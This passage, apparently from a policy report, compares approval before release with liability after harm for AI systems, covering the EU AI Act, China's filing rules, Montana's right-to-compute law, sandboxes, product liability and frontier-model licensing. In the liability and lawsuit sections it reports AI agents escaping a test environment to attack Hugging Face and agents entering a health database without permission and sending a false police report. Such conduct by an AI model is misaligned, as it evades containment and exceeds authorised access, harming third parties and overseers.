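
A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore gathers the evidence, judges it and signs the declaration. It has a burden of production, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone else before the sale. Authorities can later demand the evidence and order the company to correct or withdraw the system.

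Self-assessment costs little and avoids the wait for an outside assessor. But the company decides whether its own product meets the standard of proof, and an optimistic company may not notice that its evidence is poor. The Act lets the European Commission move the other seven areas to outside assessment, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

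If the hospital's tool counts as a medical device, as it probably would in Europe, its maker follows the device rules, which normally require a notified body to assess it. Otherwise, the maker does the assessment.

### Arguing that a listed use is not high-risk

The Act presumes that a listed use is high-risk, but the provider can rebut the presumption. It has to show that the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must fit one of four descriptions:

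- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission reads these grounds narrowly and treats the list as complete, so a system can't qualify by being harmless in some other way. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that sorts job applications by department would probably qualify under the first ground, but one that scores applicants would not. The hospital's tool probably wouldn't qualify either, because it uses personal data to judge each patient's health, which is a form of profiling.

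The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also cover chatbots and other systems with many uses. A system marketed as suitable for almost anything may count as high-risk even if its terms of service exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, but they would make it harder to avoid the rules with a disclaimer.

No authority has to agree that a system is exempt. The provider writes down its assessment before the sale, registers the system in an EU database and hands over the assessment if an authority asks. The original Act also required the provider to include a short summary of its reasons in the database. The July amendments deleted that requirement to cut costs, so outsiders will see which ground the provider claims but not why the provider thinks it applies.

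Not having to publish a summary probably saves the provider little, since it still has to write the full assessment. A public summary would have made it easy for journalists and competitors to spot a doubtful claim. The rule for American federal agencies is more open on this point, because they normally have to publish such a summary.

### What the delay allows

The requirements for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The EU postponed the first by 16 months and the second by 12 because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, companies received the detailed guidance they had asked for in the same week that the deadlines moved.

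With the delay, the EU let almost every system go ahead while nobody is ready to run the test, whether the system marks exams or helps the police assess suspects. In the earlier example, the right decision depended on how large the possible harm H was. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply in the meantime, but they don't require the same evidence before use.

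A privately used system that is on the market before the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model or type, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exemption gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the system safer. Most software changes often enough that the exemption may not last long. Congress was stricter in 1962, when it required the FDA to review drugs already on the market under the new standard.

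### China's filing system

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of Chinese AI law, lists similar duties for recommendation algorithms from 2022 and for synthetic media from 2023. The rules for generative AI followed in August 2023 and don't apply to systems that a company uses only internally.

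In practice, "filing" in China works as approval rather than notice. In late 2025, an in-car assistant from Mercedes-Benz passed a review by several national authorities. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* describes it as the first foreign company's model "approved for operation" in the city. A service that skips the process risks removal, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and app stores must check compliance before listing certain services.

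The company submits its security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, reviewers at the company check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

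These thresholds are much more specific than anything in the AI Act, and the last one at least discourages companies from building models that refuse everything. But much of what counts as unacceptable is political, beginning with content that incites people to subvert state power, so passing is weak evidence that a service is safe in other respects.

The provincial internet office examines an application first, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, makes the final decision. If an app only calls a model that has already been approved, its developer goes through a lighter process and registers with the local office, much as a device maker in the United States can rely on an earlier device.

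China had approved 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 approved services and another 955 locally registered apps as of 31 October 2026. The regulator approved about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026.

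These totals show that the regulator can handle many applications, but not how strict it is, because the notices leave out applications that it refused or that companies withdrew. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that city officials in Beijing claim to have cut the average filing time there to two months by giving companies individual guidance.

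### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly asked for something similar. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label the models' output as possibly unreliable. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

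The advisory set no standard for reliability and no deadline for the government to answer. Every language model makes mistakes, so on a literal reading the rule covered all of them. Start-up founders protested, and the minister said it was aimed at large platforms. Lawyers doubted that the advisory was binding. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that still called for labels but no longer required permission.

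The rule lasted only two weeks, so there is little evidence of how approval would have worked. The episode still shows how much an approval rule depends on a standard and on somebody able to apply it. Without them, companies could only have guessed what would earn permission, and the ministry could have refused a model because it disliked its answers.

### When the government has to justify the restriction

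Montana's governor signed the first American "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own and use computational resources, including software and machine learning, for lawful purposes. Any restriction that infringes on fundamental rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to fulfil a compelling government interest.

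This standard resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test that American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights. Courts normally uphold an economic regulation unless the challenger shows that it has no reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. In Montana, the government must instead show that its aim is of the highest order and that nothing less restrictive would achieve it.

The Act applies to permits and tests as well as bans. Suppose a city in Montana wanted private hospitals to get a permit before using AI to rank emergency patients. The city would have to show that a milder rule, such as a duty to report mistakes, would not protect patients well enough. But the hospitals and the tool's developer would hold most of the evidence, so the city could face the same circular problem Casper and colleagues found with disclosure rules.

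The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* presents the law as filling a gap in AI lawmaking. Supporters can partly answer the objection because the Act names several interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. An official who wants to act against one of these known harms therefore has less to prove. Action is hardest to justify against new harms, which precautionary rules are meant to catch.

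The law may limit government less than its standard suggests. A court could read the phrase about fundamental rights as a separate condition, requiring a company to show first that a restriction infringes on its property or expression. The Act binds the state and its local governments but not the federal government. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass an AI law that overrides it. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a constitutional amendment, which would be much harder to undo.

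Montana's Act imposes only one duty on users of AI. Anyone who lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. The bill originally required a way to shut the system down, but legislators replaced that requirement with the policy. The Act exempts systems from the duty on four grounds that closely match those in the EU's AI Act. The EU requires providers that rely on these grounds to document their reasons and register, but Montana requires neither.

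### Cars that makers certify and cars that authorities approve

The US and the EU regulate new cars differently. An American carmaker certifies for itself that its vehicles meet federal safety standards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it tests some vehicles afterwards and can order recalls. In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval: a national authority must be satisfied that the design meets the rules before anyone can sell the car. One country's approval is normally valid throughout the EU.

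No US federal standard sets how well an automated system has to drive, so a company can add one to an otherwise ordinary car without federal approval. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. No company offered driverless taxis on that scale in the EU. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which needs a driver to supervise it, became available to all North American buyers in November 2022, while European owners were still waiting for it three years later.

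But the approval regime was faster in one case. Mercedes-Benz makes a system that drives in slow motorway traffic and lets the driver look away from the road. Germany approved it in December 2021 under an international rule that set out what such a system had to do, and customers could buy it there the following May. Nevada became the first American state to accept it in January 2023. A clear standard may have helped, because the company knew what it had to prove.

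The best safety data on driverless cars come from the United States, where they have done most of their driving. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries. The company has an interest in the result, but the difference is large and the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. If the study is right, a rule that kept these cars off the road until now would have led to more injuries.

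Other companies did worse. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Many of those cars had been on the road for years. An approval process might have caught the Autopilot problem earlier, though it could easily have missed the risk of an unusual accident like Cruise's.

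The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring approval. California requires its own permits for driverless cars, so Waymo needed approval to operate in San Francisco, and the state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident. Chinese cities also require permits and have large fleets of driverless taxis. The leading companies are American and Chinese, and they would probably have started at home under almost any rule.

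The two regimes are also more alike than their names suggest. American standards assume that a car has a human driver, so a vehicle without the usual controls may need a federal exemption, which covers only 2,500 vehicles a year for each maker. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allowed 1,500 a year of each type. We also can't judge the regimes by overall road deaths. In 2024, the United States had about 115 deaths per million people and the EU about 45, but Americans drive much more, and differences in roads, speeds and vehicle size explain much of the gap.

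### What sandboxes have achieved

A regulatory sandbox, the small supervised trial that Kaivanto defends, is a compromise between the presumptions for and against adoption. It lets a company try its product on real customers before it has met every requirement. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first one in 2015, and many countries now use sandboxes for AI.

In a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, a company and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. If the company follows the plan in good faith, it won't face fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage. It can also use the authority's report on the project as evidence in its conformity assessment. Each member state must have access to at least one working sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. Smaller companies get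 priority in any sandbox that the EU's AI Office sets up.

The best evidence on the effects of regulatory sandboxes comes from British finance. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli et al., 2024) compares companies that entered the sandbox with similar companies that did not. Those that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The effect was larger for small and young companies, which suggests that a regulator's attention reassures investors who can't easily judge a new company.

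Money raised is a poor measure of whether a sandbox protects anyone. The regulator chose which companies to admit and may have picked ones that were already promising in ways the comparison did not capture. The study also doesn't show whether customers were harmed less, or whether the regulator learned anything that improved its rules. There is no comparable study of AI sandboxes, most of which are too new to evaluate this way.

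Sandboxes can also leave injured people worse off. Tran points out in *Who Foots the Bill* that someone who sues for negligence often relies on the defendant's breach of a safety rule, which is harder to show if the regulator has suspended the rule. Companies may also choose the sandbox with the loosest terms. Tran proposes a public fund that would compensate victims without their having to prove fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. That seems reasonable, since the public gets much of the benefit of what the trial reveals, but a fund that pays for everything would give the company less reason to be careful.

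Tran adds that calling a policy an experiment lowers the burden of proof for relaxing a rule. This is dangerous if nobody decides in advance what result would count as failure. A good plan for the hospital's tool might allow a three-month trial in one emergency room, with a nurse checking every ranking, and end it early if the tool missed more urgent patients than the nurses had.

### Do approval rules delay AI or favour large companies?

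Several AI products have reached Europe late, but the AI Act's high-risk rules can't have delayed them directly because those rules don't apply yet. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States in March 2023 and in the EU that July, after the Irish data protection authority raised privacy questions. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the EU's competition rules. Privacy and competition rules can delay AI products, but neither set of rules requires AI to be approved before release.

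The evidence from China is more direct. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the authorities cleared it. Foreign companies have faced longer delays. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, and a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows the Chinese filing for its tablets and laptops as complete only in November 2026. Apple spent some of that time finding a Chinese partner to supply the technology. A company can also keep improving its model while it waits, which limits the harm from the delay.

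The argument that such rules favour large companies has more support in theory than in data on AI. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 setting up one that met the Act's requirements. That is roughly a fifth to a third of annual sales for a company that sells €1 million a year, but a negligible share of Google's. Many makers of medical devices and other regulated products already have such a system and would pay much less. The July amendments also let smaller companies use simplified documents and procedures.

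Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives some idea of what to expect from the AI Act. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have misused people's data. The privacy law also applies to almost every app, whereas the AI Act's heaviest duties fall on a limited list of uses.

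Evidence from medical devices is more relevant because it concerns approval itself. Rogers found that when the FDA moved some device types out of its strictest class, the number of first-time entrants rose sharply, though from a very low base. In China, the 955 locally registered apps suggest a different effect. Small developers can still enter the market, but most easily by building on a model that another company has already got through the full process. Mercedes-Benz also did this, with a model from the Chinese company behind Douyin. The rule may therefore do more to make AI products depend on fewer suppliers than to reduce the number of products.

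The AI Act could soon provide a better test. From December 2027, a new program that ranks job applicants will need a conformity assessment, while one that ranks sales leads will not. Researchers could compare how many products of each kind reach the market before and after that date, and how many come from small companies. They would need to start counting now and allow for companies that rush to launch before the deadline.

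## Can liability after harm replace approval before release?

Where an AI product can be sold without approval, the law relies heavily on lawsuits to keep it safe. A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, even if no authority reviews the product. But this works only if victims can find out what hurt them, prove it in court and collect damages.

### When is the threat of a lawsuit enough?

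In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) compares liability with rules that apply before harm occurs. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability is suited to the ordinary accidents that courts usually handle, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

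Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than a regulator does. The maker of the hospital's ranking tool knows which patients the tool tends to misjudge and what a fix would cost. A regulator writing one rule for all such tools would probably demand too much of some makers and too little of others. A frontier developer knows its model better than outsiders do, but its advantage is smaller because whether the model could help someone start a pandemic depends partly on facts about biological weapons that governments keep secret.

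The two cases differ most clearly in the company's ability to pay. An established maker of hospital software can usually afford to compensate a few injured patients. But suppose a frontier developer is worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. Suppose also that a precaution costing $1 billion a year would lower the annual chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would save society $10 billion a year on average, but it would save the developer only $500 million, because the developer can't lose more than it has. A developer that cared only about money would therefore reject the precaution, even though its benefit to society is ten times its cost.

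Small companies have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a start-up with $2 million can't pay for one serious brain injury. This may explain why Rogers found that exposing device makers to more lawsuits improved safety mainly among large companies.

Even with the ordinary product, victims may not sue, because the family of a patient whom the tool ranked too low may never learn of the mistake. If one victim in 20 sues and wins, the maker pays for a twentieth of the harm and has too little reason to fix the tool. After a catastrophe, survivors would certainly want to sue, but they might not be able to trace a homemade virus to a particular model. Nobody could sue if the catastrophe killed everyone.

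For most products, liability is cheaper to administer than approval, because courts deal only with the few that hurt someone, while an approval authority has to examine them all. But there are few frontier AI developers, so reviewing their models would cost little compared with the harm those models could cause.

Liability can do much of what approval would do for the ranking tool, provided that somebody keeps records that reveal its mistakes. It can't for a catastrophe, mainly because the developer could never pay for the harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why liability and regulation often work best together. Regulators don't know how dangerous each company's activity is, and companies may escape paying for the harm they do. A minimum standard restrains companies that lawsuits wouldn't deter, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the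 riskiest companies a reason to do more than the minimum.

#### Making developers pay for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strengthening liability for catastrophes by charging developers while they can still pay. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer would owe another $100 million.

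An incident of roughly this kind has already happened. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

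Weil's idea is appealing because it would reward developers for preventing accidents that haven't happened yet. However, a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts can't agree on. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, which would usually rule out large awards for small incidents. The method also works only if a near miss comes before the disaster.

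### Can insurance or a fund cover the rest?

A law could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims get paid even if the developer goes bankrupt. The insurer would then have its own reason to check how careful the developer is. American fire codes developed partly in this way. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the association that writes those codes.

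Insurers, however, are seeking to exclude AI from corporate policies. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, so they struggle to price the risk. Specialist policies exist, but they pay at most $25–50 million per customer, and OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million. If the exclusions spread, cautious organisations might be unable to use AI even where the law permits it. A hospital, for example, might decide against the ranking tool because nobody will insure it.

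None of this insurance cover comes close to the cost of a catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors such an incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a public backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators share the next layer of losses, and the law caps their total liability at roughly $16 billion. This makes payment more certain but also limits how much an operator can lose. Congress could accept that limit partly because reactors need a federal licence before they start. Capping AI developers' liability without any prior review would adopt the limit without the licensing that helped justify it.

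Compensation funds, such as the one Tran proposes for sandboxes, can also pay victims when a developer can't. But they have the same weakness unless each developer's contributions rise with the risk it creates.

### What an injured person has to prove in Europe

Someone who sues normally bears the burden of proof, and AI can make that burden very hard to meet. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, eases that burden for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Makers are liable for defective products even if they were careful, and a contract can't take away an injured person's right to compensation.

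Suppose the ranking tool puts a woman with a stroke near the bottom of the list, and she is left disabled. She still has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But first she can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, such as its test results for stroke patients. For that, she only has to show that her claim is plausible, perhaps with the nurse's note that one side of her face was drooping. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

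The court must then presume part of her case in any of these situations:

| What the court presumes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product was defective | The maker fails to disclose the relevant evidence | The developer withholds its test results |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The developer skipped a test that medical device law requires |
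| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The tool ranked every patient as "not urgent" for an hour |
| The defect caused the harm | The defect is established, and the harm is typical of it | The tool often misses strokes, and she was disabled after a long wait |
| Either of these, or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Nobody can explain the ranking, but experts think a defect is the likely reason |

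The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It could, for example, use hospital records to show that the patient arrived too late for any treatment to help. It can't avoid liability by blaming the nurse who followed the ranking, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

The developer also has several defences, which it must prove. One is that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update that the maker controlled, so it will seldom help an AI company. Another is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the maker still controlled the product. This could matter a great deal for AI, because if no test can reliably find a hidden objective in a model, a developer may be able to argue that the objective was undiscoverable.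 This defence makes liability weakest for the least understood dangers, though member states may remove it under certain conditions.

The second presumption in the table works only if there is a safety rule to break. Because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, victims can't yet rely on a breach of them. Delaying pre-release regulation can therefore also make liability harder to enforce. The woman in the example is better placed than most victims because medical device law already applies.

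#### The directive that never arrived

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover claims by job applicants rejected by a biased program, or claims against a hospital for using an AI tool carelessly.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with claims like these. According to a draft from the Council of the European Union, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for harm caused by someone's fault. If a claimant proved the fault, a court could in some cases have presumed that the fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. These claims now depend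 on each country's law, and the claimant usually has to prove both the fault and the causal link.

### When approval protects the maker

Under the European directive, a maker can defend itself by showing that obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but not just by showing that its product met the rules. American law on medical devices is more generous to makers, but only when the FDA has reviewed the device thoroughly.

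Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared its wire for sale through the 510(k) process, which is based on similarity to an older device. The manufacturer, Medtronic, argued that her lawsuit was blocked by a 1976 federal statute that bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue because the FDA had checked that the wire was equivalent to earlier ones but had not required this particular design. The Court noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

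Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The device had premarket approval, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the lawsuit could not go ahead. The FDA had examined the design and required the company to keep to it, so a jury verdict that the design was unsafe would have contradicted the FDA's decision. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for example by building the device differently from the approved version.

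Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned in his opinion that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it may punish a design that does more good than harm. His reasoning resembles the usual argument about false refusals. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that Congress passed the 1976 law to protect patients and never meant to take away their right to sue.

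Regulators are better placed than a jury to weigh a product's overall effects, but they decide before most of the evidence exists, as the recalls of approved devices show. Strict approval need not make a manufacturer immune from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug's label even though the FDA had approved the label.

Most makers of AI devices don't have the protection that Medtronic won in *Riegel*, because very few of their products have gone through premarket approval.

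### Should certified AI developers get similar protection?

Several proposals would offer AI developers some protection from lawsuits in return for meeting a standard. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have let state-licensed private organisations certify AI developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury and property damage. The RISE Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, as long as the developers publish certain technical documents. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

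CSIS also recommends licensed private verifiers and a federal scheme like the SAFETY Act of 2002. Congress passed that law after the September 11 attacks because companies feared being sued if their security products failed to stop terrorists. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security can approve a product and limit the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires.

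These schemes could encourage developers to undergo a review that no law requires, and CSIS hopes the verifiers would also give insurers the information they lack. But the protection should match the depth of the review. The RISE Act would give immunity for disclosure alone, which is far less than Medtronic had to provide to win Riegel's case. A developer can inform its customers by publishing an honest account of a dangerous model without showing that the model is safe.

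Private certifiers also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they assess choose and pay them. For years, the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a German notified body certified the company's quality system. If certification had also blocked lawsuits, the injured women would have had even less chance of compensation.

A rebuttable presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care would be safer than immunity. The injured person would have to produce evidence of carelessness, and the developer would lose the benefit if it had hidden test results from the certifier. Limiting the presumption to the risks and model version the certifier had examined would also make sense. Protection makes least sense for catastrophes, because a developer already has too little to lose from a disaster it can't pay for, and immunity would leave it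 with even less to lose.

### Asking a court to stop development

Liability normally follows an injury, but a court can also order a company to stop doing something dangerous. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. No legislature has passed such a prohibition.

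The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under this law, but they can ask for a court order if they have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the community's health or rights.

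Some of their evidence is about past harm. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint describes AI agents that got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest is about possible future harm, and much of that evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

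The burden of proof is on the nonprofits, and the companies can carry on unless the judge orders otherwise. The past incidents are good evidence that the companies have failed to contain some of their agents. That might justify an order to improve containment and monitoring, but it falls far short of justifying a ban on all new models. To get the ban, the nonprofits need to prove a danger that has not yet materialised, and courts have traditionally wanted strong evidence before stopping a nuisance in advance. Amodei's figure shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it is a personal estimate, and a judge can't use it to identify which model would cause the harm.

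Using such statements in court could also discourage executives from making them. Casper and colleagues noted that lawyers already advise companies not to write about dangers. A successful case built on public warnings would make that advice more persuasive.

Government lawyers have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Florida's order would resemble an approval regime. The eight states' order would put the burden on OpenAI, as Stewart's prohibitory version of the precautionary principle does. That standard may be impossible to meet with present methods.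 After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed, but the company had other reasons to pause after the July attack.

If the nonprofits won, the order would bind only the five companies they sued, and developers elsewhere could continue. To have the ban lifted, each company would have to return to court and persuade a judge that circumstances had changed. The judge, who would have no technical staff or agreed standard of proof, would then decide whether frontier models were safe enough to build.

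## Should frontier models need approval before release?

A licensing agency could have the technical staff and agreed standard that a judge would lack. Under most proposals, developers would need the agency's approval before they sold access to a new model or let anyone download it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency for the most capable AI projects in his May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, which AI Now Institute reproduces. The agency could also revoke licences. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself, and independent auditors would check the results.

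### The case for a licence

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, that misuse is hard to prevent once people have access, and that a stolen or published model can spread beyond anyone's control. Fines come after the harm, so the paper suggests requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

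To get a deployment licence, a developer would show that it had met safety standards. A development licence might require protection against theft, a risk assessment before each large training run, and a register of safety incidents. Regulating development has precedents too. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who work with the most dangerous germs must register with the government and accept inspections.

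Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the riskiest AI, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seem inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. The evidence of possible harm is much stronger now. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It is harder to tell whether weaker rules are inadequate, because those for frontier models are so new.

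The AI Now Institute adds that large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense, but they can't ignore an agency that controls whether they may sell a product. The institute also wants developers to show that a system brings benefits, since nobody can weigh its risks without knowing what it is good for.

However, the institute thinks this approach suits applications better than the general models they run on. An authority can check whether a hospital's ranking tool gets stroke patients to a doctor sooner, but it can't list everything that millions of people might do with the general model behind the tool. For those models, the institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

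Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulation start before a model is trained. Developers would first notify the government of any training run above a threshold of computing power, such as 10^26 operations. Later they would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need permission to begin. Release would require a separate decision. Governments could enforce these rules by controlling who can acquire large numbers of advanced chips, because only five to ten companies in the world matter for this purpose. An international agency would inspect each country's system, and countries that refused to take part would lose access to the chips.

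### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what an approval system needs to work. A drug regulator can identify the product and the company, watch the tests, and look for harms that doctors already know how to measure. Frontier AI doesn't yet meet these conditions, although Carpenter and Ezell think it might eventually.

#### What exactly is the product?

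Every packet of a drug contains the same molecule, but a developer can change a model's behaviour with a little more training, and a customer can connect the model to new tools and software. Either change could make it more dangerous. If the agency treats every change as a new product, it will have to review the same model repeatedly, but if it reviews only new training runs, it may miss a dangerous change. Evidence about a model is also harder to combine than evidence about a drug, because reports from thousands of businesses may concern thousands of different variants.

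The agency could borrow the FDA's method for AI medical devices and approve a range of future changes in advance, along with the tests for each. That would work for a developer that keeps the model on its own computers, but it wouldn't bind other people who had downloaded the model and could alter it.

#### Harms that nobody can list

Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they can measure the damage well. Reviewers of a frontier model may be unable to name all the harms it could do, let alone give each a probability. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave, but they will mostly test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that American financial institutions ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

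#### Harm to people who never used it

A bad drug mainly injures the patients who take it, but a model that helped one user release a virus could lead to deaths in countries where nobody had access to the model. A small trial is therefore much less useful for models than for drugs, because the people at risk are not the people in the trial. Cross-border harm also limits what one country can achieve by refusing approval, since the developer could release the model elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicine.

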